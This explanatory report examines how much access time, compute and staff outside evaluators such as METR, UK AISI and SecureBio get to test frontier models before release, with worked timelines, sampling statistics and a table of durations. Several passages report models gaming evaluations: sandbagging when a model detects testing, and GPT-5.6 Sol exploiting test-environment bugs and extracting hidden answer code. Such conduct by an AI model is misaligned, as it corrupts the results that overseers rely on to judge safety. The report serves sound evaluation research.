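# How much time and compute outside evaluators get to test frontier AI models before release

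## What is a pre-deployment test, and which resources can run short?

A pre-deployment test is an evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it. The term mostly refers to testing frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the state of the art, for dangerous capabilities: whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or do AI research with little human help. Developers' own staff do most of this testing, but since 2023 some government institutes and independent organisations, the outside evaluators, have done part of it. They have limited computing power, few enough engineers that staff can run short, and a limited number of days with the unreleased model. A test that runs short of any of these may miss something the model can do. This matters because, according to *Expanding External Access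 to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), companies increasingly cite outside results as evidence that a model is safe enough to release.

### From training to release

A developer trains a large model over weeks or months and saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Checkpoints of the same model can differ a good deal, since the later stages of training teach it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. The model often has no single finish date. The developer picks a promising checkpoint, tests it, perhaps trains it further, and eventually releases a version with a system card, a long public document on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

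Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows how wide a range of subjects a developer's own tests can cover. They include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, resistance to misuse, and the model's conduct as an agent, when it acts on a computer over many steps instead of answering one question. Outside testing is a small part of the summary. Anthropic reports that external findings were consistent with its own judgement that the model is far from replacing its researchers.

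Outside evaluators usually begin testing after the developer has a checkpoint worth testing and before the release date. The model stays on the developer's machines, and the evaluators query it through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to the model and receive its replies. The period when they can do this is called the access window. OpenAI (2025) described its terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement and get early checkpoints, along with some of OpenAI's internal results. When the question requires it, they also get a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Without one, evaluators can mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. OpenAI offers payment or free use of the model, which some evaluators decline, and it reviews and approves what they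 publish.

Outside evaluators sometimes review a developer's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain its downloadable gpt-oss models for biological or cyber attacks. Few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure for these experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders to criticise its methods.

### Who the outside evaluators are

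The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Its American counterpart is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. METR is a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, especially in software and AI research. Apollo Research, an AI safety group, looks for scheming, which is when a model pursues an aim while hiding it from people. SecureBio works on biological risks and is known for a test of practical virology knowledge. Irregular is a security firm that tests what models can do in cyberattacks.

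None of them licenses models. Eastern Eye points out that AISI does not approve or ban models, and AISI itself wrote in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its tests are not "government safety certificates". Evaluators depend on the developer's cooperation for all their pre-release work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, and that when developers do give more access, they can substantially influence the work's timing, scope and publication.

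This arrangement has begun to change. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. An evaluator inside the company can observe a model during training and talk to the people building it, so the length of an API window would matter less. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that many details are still unsettled, including what information such evaluators should see.

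### Time, compute and labour

A language model only takes in and produces text. To test whether it can, for example, break into a practice computer system, an evaluator needs software that passes the model's commands to a real machine, returns the output, keeps track of what has happened so far and stops the attempt at some point. This software is called a harness (many authors say "scaffold"). The model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Every token uses inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model rather than train it. Evaluators therefore set a token budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt.

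Models rarely do their best on the first try with an unfamiliar harness. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do by rewriting prompts, adding tools, changing the harness or training the model further. When a test gets too little time, compute or engineering, evaluators measure less than the model can do. This is called under-elicitation, and how it happens depends on which resource was short.

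*Calendar time.* Suppose evaluators give a model forty hacking exercises and discover on the last afternoon of their access that a dozen were logged as failures because the target machine crashed before the model reached it. With another week, they could repair the machines and rerun the exercises. With no time left, they can only drop those exercises or report a score that is too low. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less of access usually cannot rerun failed tests, design new ones, or build a harness suited to the model.

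*Inference compute.* A model searching for a security flaw in a large program may have to read most of the code first. If its token budget runs out while it is still reading, the attempt counts as a failure, although the same model might have found the flaw with ten times the tokens. The number of attempts also matters. A model that solves a task once in twenty tries on average will fail six times in a row about 74 percent of the time and sixty times in a row only about 5 percent of the time, but sixty attempts use ten times as much compute. Some evaluators therefore plot success against the compute allowed, which gives a capability curve instead of a single score.

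Evaluators can run short of engineering labour, which they need to find and fix faults in the harness. For example, a harness might shorten long outputs to their first hundred lines when the error message the model needs is in the last line. The model then keeps guessing until it runs out of attempts. An engineer would quickly spot the fault in the transcript, but needs time to read it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this kind of repair as a normal part of the job. Before the main test, staff choose a harness using a small practice set of tasks and adjust it to remove spurious failures.

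To some extent, evaluators can trade one resource for another. A larger team can get more done in the same two weeks, and a cap on how fast the API answers turns a shortage of compute into a shortage of days. Charnock and colleagues assume a constant number of staff when they discuss time frames, so in their analysis a longer window means more expert hours. But no number of extra tokens will help a model whose harness keeps deleting its notes. The developer decides when the window opens and often supplies the tokens, while the evaluator has to find the engineers. METR, for example, accepts access and tokens from companies but no payment, as it states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

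### Why successes count for more than failures

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. One genuine example is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it cannot would mean ruling out every prompt, tool, harness and budget that somebody might try later, which no test does. AISI used prompting, fine-tuning, better harnesses and attacks on safeguards, but in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a review of its first year, it still considered itself a long way from claiming that it had reached the most that a well-motivated actor could achieve.

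METR's test of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 ran short of hard tasks, which take labour to build. METR (2026) picked 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper bound without more hard tasks. It still judged the model likely unable to fully and reliably automate research projects of several weeks, drawing on the general trend in AI capabilities and information from Anthropic as well as the test. For the successor, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's information from the start. It used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and added a small number of its own tests. This is sensible when testing alone cannot settle the matter, but it makes the outside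 opinion depend more on what the developer provides.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. This also leads them to underestimate what the model can do, but more days or tokens will not necessarily fix the problem.

Some tests are exceptions and make a model look more capable than it is, most dramatically when the model cheats. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in the working time of a human expert) at which it predicts that a model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50 percent. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment at a higher rate than any public model METR had run on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure,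 which is METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A model that cheated on a task might or might not have been able to complete it honestly, so even counting cheating as failure can err in either direction.

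Overestimates also have more ordinary causes. If evaluators tune a harness on the same tasks they later use for scoring, the score will be too high, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. A scoring rule can also be too lenient. In March 2026, METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic checks of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. A shortage of time contributes too, because people have to review suspicious runs by hand and a hurried team will review fewer of them.

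Even a genuine success holds only for the conditions of the test. AISI sometimes switches off a developer's safeguards and allows internet access to measure the most a model can do. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* points out that this limits how directly the results apply to ordinary customers. A genuine success that has been checked still proves that the model has the capability, but a failure proves very little unless one knows how hard the evaluators tried.

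### Why an access window is longer than the testing time

When reports of outside tests give a duration, it tends to be the length of the access window. For example, METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days and called its evaluation preliminary. Testing time, the number of working days spent on tests, is usually shorter than the access window.

Evaluators spend part of the window getting the model to run. An unreleased model often comes with new API behaviour, and METR has to set up access controls and debug the connection before it can measure anything. Its main test consists of about 1,000 runs, which in theory take around a day. In practice, infrastructure breaks and runs need restarting, and the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. If the window is set in calendar days, weekends reduce the working time further, since seven calendar days include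 only five working days. Runs can continue over the weekend, but a run that crashes on Friday night may not be restarted until Monday.

Evaluators also lose some testing time at the end of the window, because a report meant to influence a release has to be checked and delivered before it. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 test before it went into the system card. In its first year, AISI estimated that its lightest, fully automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality assurance and reporting included. To save time, it drafted and reviewed the outline of its report before the model arrived. In a hypothetical window of ten business days, if access problems, elicitation, and checking and writing take two days each, four days remain for the main runs, and one bad crash can use up two of them.

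Evaluators may also test a different version of the model from the one released. A developer may replace an early checkpoint during the testing window, so that evaluators have to redo some of their work, or it may keep training the model after the window closes. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's launch in February 2025. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) recorded its observations on September 23, using a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early", and published them on November 9. Starting early gives evaluators more time but leaves some doubt about whether their findings still apply. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models, which are available sooner and resemble the one that the developer will release. In its view, how close the resemblance has to be was an open scientific question.

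## What takes up the time in an evaluation?

METR's time-horizon evaluation takes one to two weeks or more, and nearly all the steps it has published need people. The 1,000 or so runs should in theory take only about a day. Preparation, repairs and checking take up the rest of the time.

### Preparing the model and the harness

Small differences between APIs can cause problems when staff first connect a new model to the harness. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, the API lacked a setting for requesting several replies to the same prompt. As a result, METR's harness used more tokens per action, so METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest up to then. An engineer has to notice a problem like this and work out how it affects the test, so adding more machines does not help.

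The terms of access can also limit what evaluators do, however many days they have. METR keeps most of its tasks private and runs them only where the provider retains no data. OpenAI supplied a version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with visible reasoning, but did not guarantee zero data retention for it. METR read the reasoning in 81 transcripts from RE-Bench, a public set of AI research tasks, and from two collections of ready-made scenarios. The retention terms probably explain the small sample. METR hoped to cover all its main runs in future evaluations.

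The next step is elicitation on the small practice set, where staff choose among general-purpose harnesses, such as ReAct and Triframe, and coding products, such as Claude Code and Codex. In each round, they run the tasks, read the transcripts, guess why the model failed and change the harness. Extra machines shorten the runs, but the next round cannot start until someone has understood the results of the last one. Teams that stop after one or two rounds may record a much lower score than the model could reach, since harness changes alone can raise it.

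### The main runs

METR then starts six runs on each task in a separate, larger test set. The current suite has 228 tasks (METR, 2026): 66 very short ones, 157 longer software tasks and the 5 from RE-Bench. Six runs on each would total 1,368. Without the very short tasks, the total is 972, which probably explains the figure of about 1,000.

More machines help most at this step because the runs do not depend on one another. If the average run lasted three hours, an evaluator would need 125 going at once to finish 1,000 in a day, which a developer's cap on API traffic can prevent. Adding machines does not shorten a single run, so the step takes at least as long as its longest run. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, so a task that takes an expert 30 hours might still occupy an agent for most of a working day. The minimum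 time rises as evaluators add longer tasks, as METR did in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Faulty tasks, like broken infrastructure, can force a restart, and they are common even in a suite that evaluators have used for months. When METR revised its suite of 170 tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1*, it removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring code had errors. During an evaluation, evaluators have to find each fault, fix it and repeat the runs. On a long task, the fault may not show until the run is nearly over.

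### Checking the results

After the runs finish, METR checks them for cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people then review the flagged runs and settle the scores. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor checked 385 runs and flagged 27. Reviewers decided that 14 of these, about 4 percent of all the runs, were real cheating. METR reports that marking those 14 as failures lowered the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the treatment of cheating changed the result far more. An evaluator who skips this review to save two days may publish a number that is badly wrong. A model that cheats often also takes more hours to review than one that seldom does, even with the same number of runs.

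METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens. It plots the time horizon against the tokens used, counting every unfinished run as a failure. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the time horizon rose only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, well below the limit of 32 million. If it had still been rising steeply at the limit, METR would have had to raise the limit and run tasks again. Evaluators make this check only after the runs, so if they need more runs, they find out when little testing time is left.

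Evaluators also have to read failed runs to learn how much of a low score comes from faulty tasks. METR read many of them and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required tools the model did not have. Leaving these out raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warns that this procedure biases the result upwards, because it looked for faults only where the model had failed. The same correction raised the score of the earlier GPT-5 by about as much.

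The final calculation is quick. METR fits a curve in which the probability of success on a task that takes a human expert time *t* is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer then repeats the fit on many random resamples of the data to get a confidence interval. Understanding the result takes longer, because somebody has to spot odd effects before the number goes into a report. For example, METR reports that if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed its midpoint outwards.

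### What goes first when the window is halved

In the previous section's hypothetical ten-day window, access problems, elicitation, and checking and writing each take two days, and the main runs take four. If the window is only five days, access problems still take two. Checking and writing might fit into one day if reviewers look only at flagged runs. That leaves two days for elicitation and the main runs. The runs can finish in one day if nothing breaks, which leaves one day for elicitation and no time for restarts.

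The evaluator in this example can still produce a score, but has no time for most of the work that would show whether the score is too low: trying a second harness, repeating runs with a larger token budget, reading failures and repairing tasks. Even with two weeks, METR could not finish a like-for-like comparison of harnesses for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It ran the alternatives on a somewhat different set of tasks, for what it called infrastructure reasons, and concluded that they would probably do worse than its own harness. METR did not blame a lack of time, but a team with half as long could easily drop such a comparison.

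Running each task fewer times saves compute, but it saves days only if the API is slow or limits usage. If all the runs go in parallel, three runs per task take almost as many hours as six.

Losing five days from the testing window would do the most harm when a team is testing a new kind of model or working with a developer for the first time. A team that tested the same developer's previous model a few months earlier may already have a working connection and a suitable harness, and could start the main runs almost at once.

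### When a new checkpoint arrives midway

Changes to the model can take up evaluation time, as METR's timeline for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. On November 11, it learned that the second checkpoint would be treated as final. The next day, it learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. Everything in METR's report dates from after that notice, except results clearly labelled as coming from an early checkpoint. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of the report on November 14, two days after the notice.

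So METR started its main measurements over eight days after it first got access. The 385 runs on the longer tasks come to about four per task, fewer than the six in METR's general account. METR does not explain the difference.

The first eight days were still useful. Work on the connection and the harness carries over to a new checkpoint as long as the API stays the same. Knowledge of the tasks also carries over, and METR found the seven flawed ones by reading an earlier checkpoint's failures. It also used the waiting time to send OpenAI questions about the model's training and abilities, and received answers to the most critical ones five days later. Success rates do not carry over, because the new checkpoint may be better or worse. If the model changes after an evaluator has made three of six planned runs on each task, the evaluator can discard those runs or report three runs on each of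 two models. Combining the two sets of runs makes sense only if the checkpoints behave alike, which the evaluator does not yet know.

### What fewer repeats cost

Each run in a suite like METR's ends in success or failure. If a model's true success rate on a task is *p* and an evaluator makes *n* independent runs, the standard error of the measured rate is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For six runs at *p* = 0.5, this is about 20 percentage points. If a model succeeds in three of six runs, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate is about 12 to 88 percent.

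The formula doesn't work when a model never succeeds, because a measured rate of zero gives an error of zero. The evaluator can instead find the highest success rate at which *n* failures in a row would still happen 5 percent of the time. Solving (1−*p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 39 percent for six runs.

| Runs on one task | Standard error at *p* = 0.5 | Upper bound after no successes (one-sided 95%) |
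|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 95% |
| 3 | 29 points | 63% |
| 6 | 20 points | 39% |
| 12 | 14 points | 22% |
| 30 | 9 points | 10% |
| 60 | 6 points | 5% |

A success rate of 39 percent is still dangerous, because someone who could make five attempts would succeed at least once about 92 percent of the time. In its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR included two programming projects that it expected to take a skilled person more than 20 hours, and the model failed all five attempts at each. Five failures on a project leave an upper bound of 45 percent on the model's success rate. Three of the five attempts used an early checkpoint, and the two on the later model alone leave a bound of 78 percent. METR treated these projects as a supplement to its main suite, and the results could not support much more than that.

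These bounds also assume that the runs are independent. If a single harness fault makes all thirty runs fail, the 10 percent bound gives no information about what the model could do with a better harness.

Repeats matter much less for the average over a whole suite. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates differences in difficulty between tasks from differences between a model's runs on the same task. Repeats reduce only the variation between runs. In an example from METR, GPT-5 showed both kinds of variation on tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

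Suppose a model always passes a third of the tasks in a 162-task suite, always fails another third, and passes the rest half the time. The variance between tasks would be 1/6, and the average variance between runs of one task would be 1/12. With *T* tasks and *n* runs on each, the standard error of the average score, as an estimate for all tasks of this kind, is √((1/6 + 1/(12*n*))/*T*). Halving the runs per task from six to three raises the standard error only from 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, while halving the number of tasks and keeping six runs on each raises it to 4.7.

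METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its time-horizon estimates, an uncertainty that is often a factor of two in either direction. When METR enlarged its task suite, it reported that the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. An evaluator who wants an average score but is short of compute should therefore run each task fewer times before dropping any tasks.

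An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do one particular dangerous thing needs to run the task more than once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six configurations of coding models ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses. Each configuration's overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of its ten identical runs. One model solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on an average single attempt, 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 percent in all five. Running each task once would have given a fair estimate of the average but missed many of the tasks that the model could sometimes do.

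Small differences between models also take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports from the same experiment that detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs per task, and a gain of 1 point about 36, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. A pre-deployment test rarely needs that precision, but it may need thirty runs on a handful of tasks that matter most. An evaluator can free up time and compute for those by running the easy tasks once or twice.

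### Testing that takes longer

Building a suite of tasks that a computer can score takes far longer than any pre-release testing window. Of the 31 tasks in METR's suite that it expects to take a person eight hours or more, only 5 have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), the METR researcher explained that long tasks require people with more specialised expertise, who cost more and fail more often. An evaluator who finds during the window that the model solves nearly every task has no quick way to make harder ones.

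Scoring can also need experts. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update includes a task in which models design new AI evaluations and METR researchers judge them. The models can produce hundreds of designs overnight, but a researcher has to read each one. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, is also slow. A virologist, for example, has to read each answer and decide whether it would help before choosing the next question. If the evaluator can find several virologists, they can hold separate conversations at the same time, but each conversation still goes one step at a time.

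Alignment experiments, which test what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, can be quick when the scenarios already exist. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times on each of three scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die, and reviewed all 30 reasoning traces by hand. The model never took the harmful action, which puts an upper bound of about 26 percent on how often it would do so in each scenario. A new experiment takes much longer, because researchers have to invent a situation, check that the model understands it, find out whether the model has recognised it as a test, and often start again.

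Some alignment questions cannot be settled just by giving evaluators more time. If a future model shows fewer signs of bad behaviour, it may have improved, or training may have taught it to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to tell which in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Studies with human participants take even longer. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant needed eight hours of active work for a single task, not counting any time for recruitment or analysis.

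## How long have independent evaluators had before launches?

Where the duration is public, independent evaluators have mostly had one to three weeks with a frontier model before its launch. Since April 2025, METR has had about two weeks or more in every case for which a figure exists. SecureBio had eight days with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For several 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the published accounts don't give the duration.

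*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the most complete public list of testing times. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect published durations, then spot-checked and corrected the results. The list includes the original passages, and miclchen asks readers to check them. Its dates match those in SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 and METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The list ends with GPT-5.5, in April 2026, so later entries in the table below come from documents such as SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and the system cards that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview and its successors. "Undisclosed" means that the source in the last column doesn't give the figure, though another document might. A dash means that the cited passage doesn't describe the checkpoint.

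| Model and launch or report date | Evaluator | Access window | Testing time | Checkpoint tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Undisclosed; recruiting began August 2022 | Undisclosed | – | System card, quoted by miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Varied by group | One from February 2024 | Technical report, quoted by miclchen |
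| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | Early March to late June, about 2.5 months of it before launch | Undisclosed | Several | System card, quoted by miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | At most 5 working days | – | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Undisclosed | An earlier one | System card, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Undisclosed | About a week | – | METR, quoted by miclchen |
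| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Undisclosed | 15 days or three weeks | – | System card and METR, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Began 4 weeks before release | 3 weeks | – | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | Undisclosed | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Began November 4 | 2 weeks | Two, the second declared final | METR |
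| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Less than 12 days | Undisclosed | Two | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | METR and Epoch AI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | – | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | April 2 to 9 | About 22 hours by hand, plus automated tests | Two pre-release versions | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | METR | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | A pre-release snapshot | Anthropic |
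| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | The final one and a helpful-only version | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | SecureBio | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Several, including a launch candidate and a helpful-only version | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Undisclosed | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Undisclosed | – | METR's report of September 22 |

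### What the durations measure

Some of these figures measure how long an evaluator had access to a model, and others measure how long it spent working. METR's dates for o1-preview show how long it had access. It received the smaller o1-mini on August 28, 2024, and o1-preview on September 3, and finished testing both on September 9, three days before the launch. The six days with o1-preview included a weekend, so METR had at most five working days with it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR wrote only that it did most of the work in a single week, so it may have had access for longer.

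GPT-5 is one of the few models with enough dates to distinguish how long the evaluation took from how long before the release access began. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, shared preliminary results on August 1 and published its report when the model came out on August 7. The evaluation took three weeks, and access began four weeks before the release. As miclchen points out, it is unclear whether METR could still query the model in the last week.

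OpenAI wrote in its system card that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini took 15 days, while METR wrote that it took "only three weeks". Three weeks contain 15 working days, so the figures agree if OpenAI left out weekends. If OpenAI counted calendar days, METR's figure is almost a week longer. These statements don't make clear which kind of day OpenAI meant, and any duration published without start and end dates has the same ambiguity.

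Even exact dates are a poor measure of how much work went into a test. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 from Thursday, April 2, to Thursday, April 9, 2026, eight calendar days that included six weekdays and Easter weekend. Software did most of the testing. For example, the model answered each of the 322 questions in SecureBio's virology test at least ten times, for a total of more than 3,200 answers. The model also took three other knowledge tests, a test of which requests it refused, and two sets of tasks in which it used biological software as an agent.

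The conversations by hand were a much smaller effort. Three SecureBio scientists, all with PhDs and long laboratory experience, spent a total of about 22 hours talking to the model, or roughly one working day each. Some of that time went to an earlier checkpoint, which SecureBio left out of its knowledge tests. Working full time for six eight-hour days, the three would have had 144 hours. SecureBio does not explain how it chose the number of hours, and its staff also had automated results to check. A reader who knows only that the experts had "eight days" would probably imagine several times as much expert questioning as took place.

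Effort also varied among the outside groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to Google's technical report, they had access for "a number of weeks", and some tested full time while others spent one to three days a week on it. Over four weeks, a group working one day a week would have put in four days, compared with twenty for a group working full time.

### Why GPT-4 and GPT-4o look so different

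In the oldest entries, outsiders seem to have had months. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. For GPT-4o, outside red-teamers had access to various checkpoints from early March 2024, about two and a half months before the launch on May 13.

These periods cover whole testing programmes. OpenAI could add experts at any point and ask each for a few hours, and the quoted passages from the two system cards don't say how much time any one person had. METR, by contrast, was a single team that had to fit its entire evaluation of o1-preview into six days. A fair comparison would need either the total length of outside testing for o1-preview or the length of time a single team had access to GPT-4.

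Red-teaming programmes have also continued alongside the shorter evaluations. Microsoft's AI red team spent several weeks testing checkpoints of GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, according to the system card quoted by miclchen. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so this test was not independent, but it shows that a developer can run a long programme and a three-week evaluation for the same launch.

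METR has published some of its findings only after a model's launch. Its report on GPT-4o is dated August 7, 2024, twelve weeks after the launch. Its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, is dated April 4 of that year. METR may have given the developers its findings earlier. For o1-preview, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it published its findings on launch day.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

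On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" for their evaluations, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the then-unreleased o3 had days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week and that one of them called the change "reckless".

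Critics also objected to how OpenAI tested its models. The company had committed to testing whether people could misuse versions of its models that had been given further specialised training, for example to develop biological weapons. This is expensive because it takes custom data, more training and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only for older and less capable models. The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini, a model from earlier in 2025, mentioned such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that it later changed.

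Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no standard required the further training. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair". The spokesperson also pointed to OpenAI's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did not say in these accounts how many days any tester had.

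Five days after the story, METR reported that it had three weeks with o3 and o4-mini. That is longer than "just days" suggests, but both accounts can be true because testers of the same model can get very different amounts of time. The newspaper's description does fit the two earlier OpenAI models in METR's record, since METR had six days with o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5.

The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker evidence because it sets the six months reportedly spent on all of GPT-4's testing against the "just days" that individual staff and groups reportedly had for their work. OpenAI may well have shortened both, but the public figures do not show that any outside evaluator once had six months and later had one week. Short testing windows also began well before the spring of 2025, since METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024.

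### Have the windows shrunk?

METR is the only independent evaluator with enough published durations to look for a trend, and its usual testing time has roughly doubled since early 2025. In 2024 and early 2025, it had about a week for each of o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then had between 15 days and three weeks for o3, three weeks of work for GPT-5, and two weeks each for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Two weeks is still less than it had for GPT-5, and half of the 20 business days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice.

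OpenAI also gave METR extra days to test GPT-5. It shared sensitive information as well, according to Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes her as saying that this increased access, together with better evaluation methods, made the test more meaningful than earlier ones.

Even if the testing window stays the same length, it may cover less of what a newer model can do, because longer tasks use up more of it. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Ten months later, it put GPT-5.6 Sol's at 11.3 hours, though that figure is unreliable.

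METR had about two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025 and about the same to test Mythos 5.1 in 2026, but the second test was much narrower. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR ran its main task suite and several other checks. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that METR used an open-ended research task called Sunlight, a contest in speeding up the training of a small language model, and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. Time may have had nothing to do with that choice, but the two windows covered quite different amounts of testing.

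Evaluators also have to cover more launches. METR published its findings on Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and its report on Opus 5.5 on September 22. The next day, it recorded observations on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2. The two ten-day windows add up to four working weeks, but the publications were three weeks apart. Unless METR's staff has grown as fast as the number of models, each model gets less attention even if no developer shortens a window.

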